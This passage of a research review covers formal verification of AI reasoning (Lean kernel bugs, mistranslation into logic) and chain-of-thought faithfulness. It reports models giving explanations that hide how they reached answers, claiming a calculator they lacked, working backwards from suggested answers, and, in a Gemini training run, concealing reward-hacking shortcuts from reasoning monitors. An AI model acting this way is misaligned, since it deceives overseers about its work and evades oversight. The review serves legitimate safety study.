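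*ProofSketch* first applies the rules until no new facts follow. If the derived facts include the statement in question, the program answers directly. If not, a language model writes a short sketch containing an answer and a few simple claims, and the program looks up each claim among the derived facts.

With Mistral 7B, the system certified 84% of answers, but only 52% of all answers were correct. Even if every correct answer was certified, at least 32% of the answers, or 96 out of 300, were certified but wrong.

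The published algorithm certifies a sketch if all the claims are among the derived facts. It never checks that the answer follows from the claims, so it can certify a wrong answer. Suppose the puzzle asks whether Bob is green, and the only derived facts are that Bob is kind and smart. The right answer is "unknown". If the model answers "true" and supports this with "Bob is kind" and "Bob is smart", both claims pass and the system certifies the answer.

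Sheshanarayana and Magar don't break down the errors by cause, so other factors, such as rules that the program misread, may have contributed. The gap is easy to close, because the derived facts already show whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Feng and colleagues require the conclusion to follow logically, as they do every other step. This may partly explain why 94.1% of the answers that passed their check on these puzzles were correct, though they also used a much stronger model.

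### Solver feedback in training

Cao, Yang and colleagues trained models to run checks while they reason, instead of checking the finished reasoning (*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, 2026). In one of their examples, Alice scored higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob. A solver can show that this doesn't follow, because if Alice has 10 points, Bob 5 and Charlie 1, Diana could have 3 or 7.

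Cao and colleagues report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning that led to correct answers, and 52.4% of the steps in reasoning that led to wrong ones. A language model translated the steps into formulas, so some of the disproved steps may have been valid but mistranslated.

After a passage of reasoning, their models write a formal check or a calculation in code, a program runs it, and the models use the output as they continue. The models learned this format first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, using about 17,000 training examples in total. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks in logic, mathematics and science, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems without formal checks or code.

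Some of this gain may come just from the ability to run code. SimpleTIR, another model of the same size that runs code but was not trained to check its logic, averaged 49.4%. It scored much higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (41.0% against 20.8%) but lower on logic.

The reinforcement learning reward depends on the format, the number of program calls and the final answer. It does not depend on whether the solver accepted a step, so a model could ignore a failed check and still earn the full reward if its answer was correct. An earlier version of the training data required an explicit verdict after every step. Models then asked the solver to confirm sums instead of calculating them, which hurt their mathematical performance, so the researchers dropped the requirement. The resulting models use a solver as a tool, but nothing guarantees that their reasoning is valid.

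### Mathematics and other subjects

The low pass rate for tax law points to a general difficulty with vague terms. A solver can apply the rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, but it cannot apply a rule about "reasonable expenses" until someone decides which expenses are reasonable, and that may be the only question in dispute.

Causal reasoning has a similar problem. Suppose a model writes that sales rose after an advertisement appeared, so the advertisement caused the rise. A system could make this step valid by adding the premise that nothing else could have raised sales. The formal check would then succeed, but the argument would depend entirely on whether that premise is true.

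In probabilistic reasoning, a program can check the calculation but rarely the numbers that go into it. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't, then a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A proof assistant can verify this result, but not whether 1% is the right figure for a particular patient, which is a medical question.

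Mathematics avoids most of these problems because definitions fix what its terms mean and a proof may use only stated assumptions. Lean's library of definitions and proved theorems, Mathlib, has 2.5 million lines (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, AI systems can produce proofs far too long for a person to read. In 2026, Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines.

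In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how the community rushed to check the proof with a new and unusually trustworthy program.

Checking a proof in Lean establishes the formal theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an accompanying proof in ordinary language may still be wrong, because the Lean version may use a different argument.

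The formal theorem can also be narrower than the published claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

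### What a Lean proof depends on

The Xena post recommends asking whether the Lean statement matches the claimed theorem, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it. The author ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, because compiling a Lean project runs its code, which could delete files.

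The axioms matter because a Lean file can add new ones, and anything follows from a false axiom. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, called `sorry`. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including `sorry`.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

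Most of Lean can contain errors without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel checks every finished proof. An error in the kernel itself is much more serious. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, that passed the kernel but was wrong. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

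de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the error. When Lean processes certain nested definitions of data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Parameters that the definition doesn't use disappeared from this type before the kernel had checked them. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression in such a place and used it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier part of Lean rejects the invalid expression. The proof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

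The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version used had a different one, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that an AI system from OpenAI later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. But Lean's release notes describe another false proof that both kernels accepted. A second kernel makes an undetected error less likely, but programs written by different people can still fail on the same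 proof.

Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function that splits text. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

AI systems have become good at finding such bugs, and some people worry that a model asked for a difficult proof might exploit one instead. Breitner had not seen an AI agent do this without being told to, and calls the worry theoretical. After people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof of its correctness, both under Breitner's supervision. People used con-leche to check the Riemann proof. The correctness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept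 a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof, but there could still be errors in the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's correctness proof, or in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura recommends checking important proofs with both versions, since the same error is very unlikely to occur in both compilers. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, but de Moura says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to the largest new projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

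## What goes wrong when natural language is translated into logic?

Even a kernel without errors checks only formal statements. For example, a model translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean might instead write that there are infinitely many prime numbers. That statement is also true, so Lean accepts a correct proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues use this example to show that the check doesn't compare the formal statement with the original sentence. Translation fidelity, or how closely their meanings match, depends on the translator alone.

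### Kinds of mistranslation

"All reviewers did not approve" can mean that none of them approved, or that not all of them did:

- None approved: ∀x (Reviewer(x) → ¬Approved(x))
- Not all approved: ¬∀x (Reviewer(x) → Approved(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The two formulas differ only in the scope of "not", which is how much of the sentence it covers. If two of three reviewers approved, "none approved" is false and "not all approved" is true. A translator has to choose one formula, and the solver receives only that formula, so it cannot detect the ambiguity. "Everyone in the office uses a printer" is also ambiguous, since there could be one shared printer or one for each person.

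Mathematical notation can be ambiguous too. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six formal readings of one integral sign, including two definitions of the area under a curve and the relation between a function and its antiderivative.

Vague terms such as "frequent flyer" cause a different problem from ambiguity. The writer of an ambiguous sentence usually meant one of its readings, but someone who writes "frequent flyer" may never have had an exact cutoff in mind. If the translator invents one, such as 20 flights a year, that choice determines the verdict on a passenger with 19 flights.

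Sentences also rely on unstated premises. The apple problem needed the premise that only Ann's gift changes her number of apples. A translation can also add conditions that the original doesn't contain. If a theorem is about all whole numbers and the translation adds the condition "n is even", the resulting theorem is weaker and may be much easier to prove.

Many everyday rules are defaults with exceptions. "Birds fly" is reasonable, but the formula "for every x, if x is a bird, then x flies" contradicts the facts that penguins are birds, that they don't fly, and that Pingu is a penguin. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver given these formulas would confirm any step, including "Ann has 100 apples left", unless the system first checked them for consistency. The translator could instead write "birds that are not exceptions fly", but then concluding that a particular bird flies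 requires a further premise that it is not an exception.

Finally, formal definitions can differ from ordinary usage. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when it subtracts natural numbers. The Lean version of the apple problem in the previous section used natural numbers, so if Ann started with 3 apples and gave away 5, Lean could prove that she has 0 left, while a human reader would say that the story is impossible.

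### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena Project blog, gives this plausible Lean version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 fixes it.

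Nobody can prove the false version in Lean, so a failed attempt at a proof might reveal the mistake. But some mistranslations are true, such as a version that covers only n = 3. That case was proved in the eighteenth century, and Lean would accept the proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean can find the error in this example quickly because the statement is short and uses only basic concepts. Other statements depend on long definitions. Buzzard reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions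 of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense for a classification, because if one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. If one entry accidentally included every group, the theorem would be trivially true.

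Some mismatches are much easier to see, such as Lean code that omits the main theorem. This happens in about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI results from the previous section that come with code.

### How often translations are wrong

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures fidelity on 178 problems from postgraduate and research mathematics. An AI system receives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and must write both in Lean. For each problem, the researchers prepared a formal statement T of the intended theorem and a set of statements called shadows. Each shadow follows from T, and together the shadows imply T. For example, if T is "A implies both B₁ and B₂", the shadows can be "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". The system's output passes if it compiles, its statement implies every shadow, and the shadows together imply its statement. This test can accept a correct statement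 that looks quite different from T.

The best system used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. About 61.8% of its outputs compiled but only 11.2% passed the test, so fewer than one in five of those that compiled proved the intended theorem.

The test agreed with human experts on 98.8% of the outputs compared, while compilation alone agreed with them on 17.8%. The experts therefore seem to have rejected about four in five outputs, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 82% of the time, still much less often than the test did. But the test needs a correct reference statement, and the researchers had to withdraw one topology problem because theirs was wrong.

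*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method for detecting mistranslations without a reference statement. The method uses a language model to generate sentences that should or should not follow from the original, translates them into Lean, and tests them against the candidate translation. For example, if the translator dropped a condition, the candidate might imply something that the original does not. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of the mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. A language model acting as a judge detected 63.3%, and checking whether the statement compiled detected 41.2%.

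This method also translates its test sentences automatically, so the same misunderstanding can affect both sides of the comparison. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge another gap. A translation can follow a different convention from the original without any proof revealing it, which they call convention drift.

Tests based on implication also have a logical limit, because any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other. A proof of B is enough to prove "if A, then B". By this standard, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are equivalent. So Mohammad and Sheikh's principle, that statements with the same logical relations to other statements mean the same thing, cannot be quite right for theorems. In practice, both tests limit the proofs they use. Mohammad and Sheikh give the prover 30 seconds, and about 77% of the proofs that Han and colleagues prepared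 need only one command. With a much stronger prover, Mohammad and Sheikh's test could become less informative, because the prover could prove more of the test statements without using the candidate.

According to *MathAtlas* (2026), earlier work on fidelity did not measure whether formal definitions match their sources, although one wrong definition can affect every theorem that uses it.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

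The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, for example by becoming infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that it can. The company published both a written proof and a Lean version. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, quotes OpenAI's account that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

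The Lean theorem is proved. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the code, the theorem shows that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A second theorem covers flows that are periodic in space. The dispute is about whether the Lean code also supports the arguments in the written proof.

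Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and the AI system only needs to find a proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument in a text. Success at the first task does not show whether the original argument was valid, because the system can replace a wrong argument with a correct one.

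In one demonstration, ChatGPT was given an invalid proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorization and returned a valid proof, so the successful check concealed the error in the original.

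They report two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. One concerns the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, where N is a differential operator. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions give these bounds, where C and K do not depend on F:

- Written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. The other mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term, which is used in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends on a local measure of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of this difference, and its proof uses a different argument.

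Neither mismatch shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is. The stronger bounds may be true, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without them. In its repository, OpenAI also promises formalizations of the papers' *results*, which does not require the intermediate steps to match. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of these two bounds cannot rely on the Lean check and has to examine the written argument.

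Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, read the written proof twice and found it convincing but incomplete in places. Villatoro accepts the mismatches but goes further, arguing that nobody will know whether the Lean proof is correct until mathematicians have examined its more than 423,500 lines, because a conceptual error in any of them would invalidate the whole proof. This overestimates what people need to read, which is only the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the axioms. If an intermediate lemma means something other than its author intended, the kernel still checks that it is true and that later steps use it correctly.

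The result also shows that a Lean theorem can match the written problem without fully capturing the question mathematicians wanted to answer. Comparing the English with the Lean could not find this gap, because it lies in the English problem itself. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem description from 2000 allows solutions with an external force, although most experts care about the case without one. The Lean theorem matches one of the official options, so it settles the problem as written. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a carefully contrived force.

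### Is resolving ambiguity an unsolvable problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about translation. In their example, a textbook gives a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients. The textbook defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

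The algebra is trivial, but n* might not exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no number fits the definition of n* and r is undefined. A Lean translation can still compile, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n* = 0 and r = 1. Lean then proves the identity with these values, even though r is undefined under the textbook's definition.

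For k ≥ 9, no algorithm can determine for every such polynomial whether n* exists, and neither could a machine that could solve the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions of the same kind to obtain problems at arbitrarily high levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which has infinitely many levels of increasingly unsolvable problems. A machine that could solve every problem at one level would still fail on some at the next. They summarise the result by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

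This summary goes well beyond the theorem, which applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or declare that none exists. A translator that may answer "I don't know" can avoid mistakes. Human mathematicians also have no general method for determining whether n* exists.

The theorem also concerns whether a defined object exists, not which of several meanings a writer intended. "All reviewers did not approve" has two readings, and both are easy to write as formulas, but it is hard to find out which one the writer meant. Even in the polynomial example, a translator could state the hidden assumption: "There is a smallest n with this property, and the identity holds for the resulting r." This statement has an exact meaning whether or not n* exists. It may still be impossible to determine whether the statement is true, but that is a problem of proof rather than translation.

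### Who decides what to check?

In ordinary software verification, someone usually writes the specification independently of the program. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that this separation disappears when a language model produces both the reasoning and the statements to be checked. Yin's example is *Safe*, the system from the previous section that translates reasoning steps into Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but the model still writes the statements and chooses which cases they cover.

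Even correct checks can miss an error if they don't cover every case. In one of Yin's experiments, the task was to find all values of a parameter a for which a function has a maximum of 3 on the interval from 0 to 2. The model gave only a = 2, but a = 0 was also correct. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that value but could not reveal that 0 was missing. A program can detect the omission by solving the equation completely and comparing its solutions with the model's, provided that the equation correctly represents the problem.

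A badly chosen check can also do harm. Yin built a system in which a language model divides mathematical problems into parts and a program verifies each part. Over three runs on 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes the variation mainly to how the model divided the problems. The checking program passed all 42 of its tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblems.

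### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is for people to read the formal statements and let the kernel check the proofs. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this means reading a short statement about familiar concepts instead of 13 million lines. People have more to read when the definitions are long, and experts still make mistakes, as the withdrawn topology problem shows. The method also takes a lot of work for a chatbot's written reasoning, because every step of every answer needs a new statement. It works better when many answers share the same rules, as in the Amazon service from the previous section.

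A language model can review statements more cheaply. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a model approves each statement or sends it back for another attempt, and the system locks approved statements while it searches for proofs. Locking stops the prover from weakening a statement to make it easier to prove, but it does not help if the reviewer approved a mistranslation. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta reported translating material from 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, with AI systems doing most of the fidelity checks. Lean users then found serious errors. One user, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised, and judged that none of them had been formalised accurately.

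Another approach is to have several models translate the same sentence and compare the results. If one produces "none approved" and another "not all approved", a solver can find a case where the two differ, such as when two of three reviewers approved. Disagreement is useful evidence that the sentence is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is faithful, because models can make the same mistake. They might all write formulas that wrongly assume ℕ excludes zero, for example. Yin does not count a second language model as independent at all. That seems too strict for models with different training, but matching translations from such models are still weaker evidence than fully independent confirmations would be.

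Back-translation turns the formal statement back into ordinary language so that a person or model can compare it with the original. It would reveal that "odd" had become "prime". A reader could easily miss the error in the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a natural back-translation would be "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ", which looks right to anyone who assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. Bastounis and colleagues add that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful, so it needs its own check.

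Asking the writer can resolve ambiguities that comparing texts cannot. The system can turn the solver's separating case into a question that the writer can answer without knowing any logic, such as "If two of the three reviewers approved, is your sentence true?" But the system must first notice the ambiguity, and the writer must be available. If a word is vague, the writer may also have had no exact meaning in mind, but can choose one.

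Controlled language prevents some ambiguities. It is a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has exactly one formal translation. Writers would have to choose between "no reviewer approved" and "at least one reviewer did not approve". This removes ambiguities of scope, but "every frequent flyer gets a free upgrade" is still just as vague, and a writer may still misunderstand a formal definition. People and language models mostly write ordinary language, so someone has to rewrite their text in the controlled language first, which can change its meaning.

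### Vague labels in interpretability

Interpretability researchers translate in the other direction, from a network's activations into words, and face some of the same problems. The label "Texas" in the Dallas experiment could mean that the features represent the state, that they respond to the word, or that they respond to anything connected with Texas. These readings lead to different predictions about how the features respond to a text on Houston that never names the state.

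A researcher can make a label more precise by using it to predict which passages will activate a feature. How much this helps depends on the passages used for comparison. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions against random text, which is an easy test because the labels "Texas", "US states" and "Texas law" might all pass it for the same feature. To tell these labels apart, a researcher would need passages about Oklahoma, Texan food and legal cases in Dallas.

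## Does a valid written argument show how the model reached its answer?

An accurate translation and a sound checker can show that a written argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the model reached its answer that way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used. Reasoning faithfulness, in this sense, is independent of validity.

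### Four combinations

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a simple addition didn't match how it had computed the answer. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, the model wrote that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a valid argument, but the attribution graph shows two parallel paths instead. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

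Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to compute them by a separate process. Written reasoning can influence an answer only if the model writes it before the answer, and this explanation came after.

In another experiment, the model had to find √0.64 as part of a longer calculation. The graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64. The model could not calculate cos(23423) this way. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards from it. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. The true value is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the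 graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

An invalid written step can also reflect the model's computation. When Zhao and colleagues' model multiplied 7 by 14 too early, turning off a feature associated with multiplication removed the error, so the written step seems to have matched what the network was doing.

| | Text reflects the computation | Text does not reflect the computation |
|---|---|---|
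| Valid | √0.64, found by computing √64 | 36 + 59, explained by carrying the 1 |
| Invalid | 7 × 14, multiplied too early | cos(23423) = 0.8, worked backwards from a suggested answer |

A formal check can tell the rows of this table apart, but not the columns.

### Hints and shortcuts

Researchers can find some unfaithful reasoning without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The models often mentioned the hint in less than 20% of these cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites this result as evidence that written reasoning can omit what shaped the answer. Reasoning with such an omission may still be valid at every step.

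Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary questions, including pairs in which "yes" cannot be the right answer to both. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. If this happens systematically, a preference for "yes" explains the answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

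Training can remove mentions of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut earns the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

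Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

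In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### How much the answer depends on the text

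Jia and Mu tested whether written steps influence the answer. They took reasoning that led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In the apple problem, they might change "3 boxes of 4 apples make 12 apples" to "make 15 apples". A model that follows the wrong step would then answer 10 instead of 7.

Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, followed the wrong step in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the unmodified tasks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it seemed to depend more on its written reasoning when the task was harder for it.

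This comparison is flawed because the researchers changed numbers or operations in the word problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks. In a second experiment to address this, false statements in word problems misled the model in 6.5% of cases, whereas changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems misled it in 64.5%. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error.

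A model that follows a wrong step in its written reasoning is clearly using that text. The result is harder to interpret if the model reads the wrong step "15 apples" and still answers 7, because it may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have detected the error and recalculated without writing that down. Jia and Mu claim only to measure how strongly the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind it.

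Other experiments suggest that many written steps are unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In the open reasoning models they tested, 30% to 60% of the steps barely affected the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps hardly reduced performance.

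### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Researchers can rarely check every step of a large model's reasoning, because it is written in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, disputes the view that a model's written reasoning records its thoughts.

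The models were trained on data from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and repeatedly picks the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. It can print a line for each cell it adds to the list or finishes exploring. The models learned to write this record, called a trace, and then a path through the maze. A program checked whether each trace was a valid run of A* on that maze.

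The researchers also trained a model on traces they had swapped between mazes. In each training example, the correct path for the maze followed a trace from a different maze.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among answers with correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 0% |

Swapped traces helped as much as correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on swapped traces found 99.5% of paths, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces. In a different type of maze, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

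Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that correct solutions and valid traces are only loosely connected. The connection seems closer on familiar mazes, given the 97.7% in the table, but judging this also requires knowing how often traces were valid when the path was wrong. On problems longer than those in its training data, a model's traces were valid for only about half of its correct paths.

The experiment shows that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument about the problem. The trace may still carry useful information, because the checking program checks each line only against the meaning it has in A*. The main experiments used models with about 380 million parameters that only solved mazes, although the researchers report largely consistent results for an 8-billion-parameter language model.

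Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that these texts are more like "mumblings" than thoughts. He thinks they help the model retrieve a likely answer from patterns in its training data, much as people mumble to jog their memory. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that even strings of dots could sometimes replace readable reasoning.

### Tasks that require written steps

Dots cannot replace written reasoning on some tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that written steps should be necessary for tasks that need much more sequential computation than a model can do in a single run.

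He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this argument into theorems. They treat a run as a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit of reasonable size can reach. Suppose a model writes its reasoning, and someone replaces the text with dots or a copy of the question. Nothing that the model worked out in earlier runs can then reach the answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling:

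accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the reasoning − ceiling

In one task, a model has to give the final order of a row of five cups after a list of rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. It can work this out by writing down the order after every rearrangement. There are 60 possible orders, so a guess is right about 1.7% of the time, and on long lists a model that doesn't write the steps can do no better. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mathematical version of this task solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, when they wrote the steps. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to chance, including in models trained with reinforcement learning.

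Proofs that some problems exceed the abilities of shallow circuits often depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures. The theory also says little about where the limit lies for a real model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem that guarantees failure on a certain task whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of their vectors, p the number of bits per value, n the input length and L the number of layers. With 32 heads, 128 values per vector and 16 bits per value, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the guarantee would then apply only to inputs of more than about 10⁷⁷ tokens. The paper accordingly uses the theorem as motivation and relies on experiments.

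He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Erasing the reasoning reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens reduced it as much, but shuffling whole sentences had almost no effect. The sentences often state the answer, so a model can find it there even when the argument is out of order. These experiments show that the models needed to write something to find the answer, but not that they used every step.

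He and colleagues stress that text can be necessary without being faithful or readable. In the cup task, a model could write "banana" for one order and "Tuesday" for another, as long as it used the words consistently. Their theorems are compatible with the maze results because the mazes had a fixed size, the models got another run for every move they wrote, and the traces may have carried information in a form that the checker could not recognise.

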